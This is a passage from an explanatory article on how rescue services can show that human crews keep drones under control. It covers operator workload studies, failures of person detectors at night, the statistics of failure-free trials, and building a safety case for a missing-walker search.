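The last column, which is the per-drone average multiplied by the number of drones, is best at 15 drones. It doesn't show that the pilots' knowledge of which drones were in trouble had fallen by more than a quarter at that number, with nearly all of the fall coming between five drones and ten. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones effectively, but their safety scores fit the lower end better. One of the licensed pilots said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". The study tested only six people, which is too few to set a precise limit, and inspecting buildings along planned routes is more predictable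 than searching a mountain.

Watching aircraft seems to be harder than watching cars, which helps to explain why no single number fits every job. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people at Cranfield University monitored a simulated vehicle for approaching hazards. They reported less awareness and more workload with a drone than with a ground vehicle. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, but from eight around the car. A vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard improved reported awareness without adding workload.

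Changes in the number of drones can also affect an operator's accuracy and workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants were asked what colour it was. Accuracy fell when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before. Even after a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. If the same holds over a real mission, an operator whose second drone has just returned to charge may not immediately have attention to spare.

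Displays that make a large swarm look manageable can also hide its faults. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* (2021), Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues report an online study of 100 people. For a large swarm, 79 preferred a heat map to individual dots, but 74 preferred the dots for detecting errors. These preferences, formed after watching short videos, don't measure how many errors anyone caught, but they suggest that a service shouldn't choose its display by asking crews which one they like.

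### People the reviewer never sees

Missed victims are the hardest failure for an observer to correct. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detection models on two public collections of aerial search pictures, with simulated smoke, rain, dust, muddy water, blur and darkness added. They set each model's alert threshold on clear pictures and kept it fixed, as a crew would have to. On one of the collections, rain reduced the models' detections by at most 11%. At the darkest setting, comparable to dim dusk, all three models found nobody. On 300 real night pictures, they found 2 of 759 people.

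An observer can see and dismiss a box mistakenly drawn around a rock. But if the software misses a person, the image looks the same as one of empty ground, and an observer who reviews only the alerts will never open it. This kind of review therefore removes false alarms but doesn't find anyone the software missed. The experiment tested the loss of visible light, so it doesn't show how well a detector would work with a thermal camera, which most rescue crews would use at night.

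Detectors have also done badly in real searches. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes how researchers ran a person detector and an anomaly detector, which flags anything unusual, on 18,759 pictures from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker. Neither produced a useful lead. The person detector missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. The paper also reports that on pictures from a police search over forest, less than 3.5% of the anomaly detectors' alerts were correct, which means at least 27 false alerts for each correct one. Such software can work, as the finds in Italy and Australia last year and this year show, but its performance depends heavily on the place and the light.

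According to *Psych-Occlusion* (2024), a person needs about 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres photographed from 30 metres up, and people do worse as distance grows and as branches hide more of the body. A drone filming a strip 50 metres wide at 10 metres per second covers that area in five seconds. The drone would have to slow to about 2.8 metres per second for one observer to keep up, or to 1.4 each if the same observer watches two drones. The alternatives are to review the pictures after the flight, add observers, or accept that nobody has looked properly at most of the ground. A service could measure its miss rate by hiding dummies where the software raises no alert and recording how many its observers find.

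### Prototypes without a rescue crew

Many published systems haven't been tested with real crews on real missions. Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke (2025), in *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs*, built a system that lets one operator run several cheap drones indoors, where satellite positioning fails. A safety pilot has to clear each drone for autonomous flight and can withdraw the clearance by moving the control sticks. The researchers measured delays and flew the drones around traffic cones and through a door. The operator sees the effect of a command after 0.84 seconds, which is too late for direct steering. The researchers planned a study with real first responders in a simulated rescue but had not yet done it.

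*A ROS2 Based Human-in-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a person direct a drone by pointing left or right. The researchers flew it only in simulation and left field deployment to future work, yet they write that their evaluation shows that the framework "meets the demands of operational SAR missions". Their results are evidence against this claim. They trained a model on computer-generated people and tested it on videos of real people, where it detected a command in about a third of the frames in which the person wasn't giving one. Retraining on real people nearly eliminated these false commands, but the new model failed in simulated fog with ten metres of visibility.

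It is reasonable to test the engineering first, since no crew should have to work with a drone that hits door frames. The problem arises when a service buys a system based on results from an earlier stage of testing than the one it needs.

### Why 299 trials

Once a service does run trials with crews, it has to decide how many are enough. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the service needs a run of successes so long that a rate of 1% would produce it less than 5% of the time:

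0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 trials, all of them free of failures. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% from 299 to 473. The service has to decide whether to allow one before testing starts, because otherwise it could keep adding trials until the results looked good. A crew and drone that fail once in 200 trials on average meet the 1% standard, but they have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

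Getting independent trials is harder than getting enough of them. Twenty crews doing 15 trials each would make 300 trials, but if one crew in ten consistently misreads the display, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 does. The trials would then miss a serious problem that affects a tenth of all crews. For mistakes that depend on the person, the number of crews matters more than the number of flights.

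By the same arithmetic, a few months without an accident is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Dallas flew 2,083 drone missions in its first summer. If none of them had injured anyone, the city could claim an injury rate below about one in 700 missions, provided the flights were alike. At 27 missions a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean an injury about every 26 days.

Interpreting accident counts also requires the number of flights, which American agencies don't have to report regularly. Data on causes can be just as hard to collect. Manzini and colleagues name pilot error as a known problem from earlier disaster deployments, but say it wasn't feasible to gather data on it during their hurricane deployments. Accident records also leave out missions that fail without an accident, such as the Boulder squad's search below South Boulder Peak.

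### Whether exercises can stand in for emergencies

The Boulder squad took its drones to 114 incidents in less than six years. At that pace it would need about 15 years to reach 299 incidents, and by then it would have replaced the drones, the software and many of the volunteers. Norway's Red Cross, which ran nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025, could reach 299 in under three months by pooling its teams' searches. But the events that test oversight most are rare even in a pool that large. If a helicopter arrives early in one search out of 50, the Norwegian teams would need about ten years to record 299 early arrivals.

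An exercise can stage the rare event every time. If crews let the helicopter through safely in 299 staged early arrivals, the service can claim a failure rate below 1% when a helicopter arrives early. If that happens in one search in 50, the service can expect less than one such failure in 5,000 searches. No service could establish this by waiting for early arrivals in real searches, but real deployments can supply the estimate of how often helicopters arrive early, which the calculation depends on.

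The main weakness of exercises is that crews may behave differently in them than on real missions. People in an exercise expect something to happen, and staying alert for 20 minutes is poor evidence of how alert they would be in the fourth hour of a quiet search. Organisers can't reproduce the fear of letting someone die, but they can reduce the difference by running some long sessions in which nothing happens, starting others at night without notice, and giving the operator frequent radio calls to answer.

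Exercises also tend to cover whatever is easy to stage. In CURSE, teams flew mostly over industrial parks, public facilities and empty countryside to avoid worrying residents, although after a hurricane most flights go to homes. Manzini and colleagues conclude that an exercise tests the working process well but the image software poorly. But they also note that the exercise exposed mistakes that real deployments hadn't, because their disaster data included no undamaged places. A search exercise should likewise include gullies with nobody in them, because a crew that always finds a dummy never practises deciding that a place is empty.

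### A safety case for the missing-walker search

A service has to combine these different forms of evidence before it can say that the operator controls the drones. Industries such as nuclear power and rail combine evidence in a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists the assumptions on which the evidence depends.

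In the walker example, the top claim might be that, in the listed conditions, a crew of one operator and a separate observer can prevent two drones from seriously harming anyone or misleading the commander about where they have searched. The argument divides this claim into four subclaims.

| Claim | What a proof covers | What a monitor checks in flight | What a trial has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
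| Loads fall only where a person has judged it safe. | The release can't open without a confirmation for that load and place. | The confirmation is recent and the drone is in the right place. | Operators refuse when someone is standing below. |
| The drones make way for the helicopter. | "Descend" always reaches the drones the operator selected. | The helicopter's position is up to date. | Busy operators give the order in time. |
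| Nobody treats unsearched ground as searched. | Software alone can't mark ground as searched. | The pictures received cover the ground assigned. | Observers find dummies that the software missed. |
| The operator knows what each drone has agreed to do. | The screen and the drone hold the same task. | The drone has acknowledged that task. | Operators can point to the ground the drones will leave out. |

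The last column contains everything that depends on a person, and the other columns help decide how many trials each entry needs. In the first row, the operator can answer too late or wrongly answer "yes". A late answer does limited harm because the drone keeps the load locked and carries it home, which engineers can prove. Fifty-nine trials without a late answer may therefore be enough, since they put the rate below 5%. After a wrong "yes", no later check protects the person underneath, so the service would want at least 299 staged drops. If it can run only 59, it should either make a weaker safety claim or add another kind of protection, such as always dropping the load ten metres to one side.

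The assumptions need as much care as the claims. For this search they might include a helicopter that transmits its position, wind below a stated speed, a thermal camera that works at the current ground temperature, and an observer with no other job. Each needs someone to check it on the night and an instruction for what to do if it stops being true. If the commander borrows the observer to work the radio, the third claim no longer holds, and ground the drones cover after that shouldn't count as searched until someone has reviewed the pictures.

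Splitting the argument into parts also limits how much must be redone after a change. A new version of the detection software would need new trials with dummies, but the proof about the release mechanism would still hold, as long as the two really are separate. If the system had a single overall score, the same update would mean redoing the whole evaluation.

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may collect evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. A service should give somebody outside the project the job of trying to disprove the case, starting at the cheapest stage. A safety case for the Boulder drone would have had to include the claim that the drone could reach the ground the squad might need to search. Anyone with a map and the drone's height limit could have disproved that in a few minutes without flying the drone.
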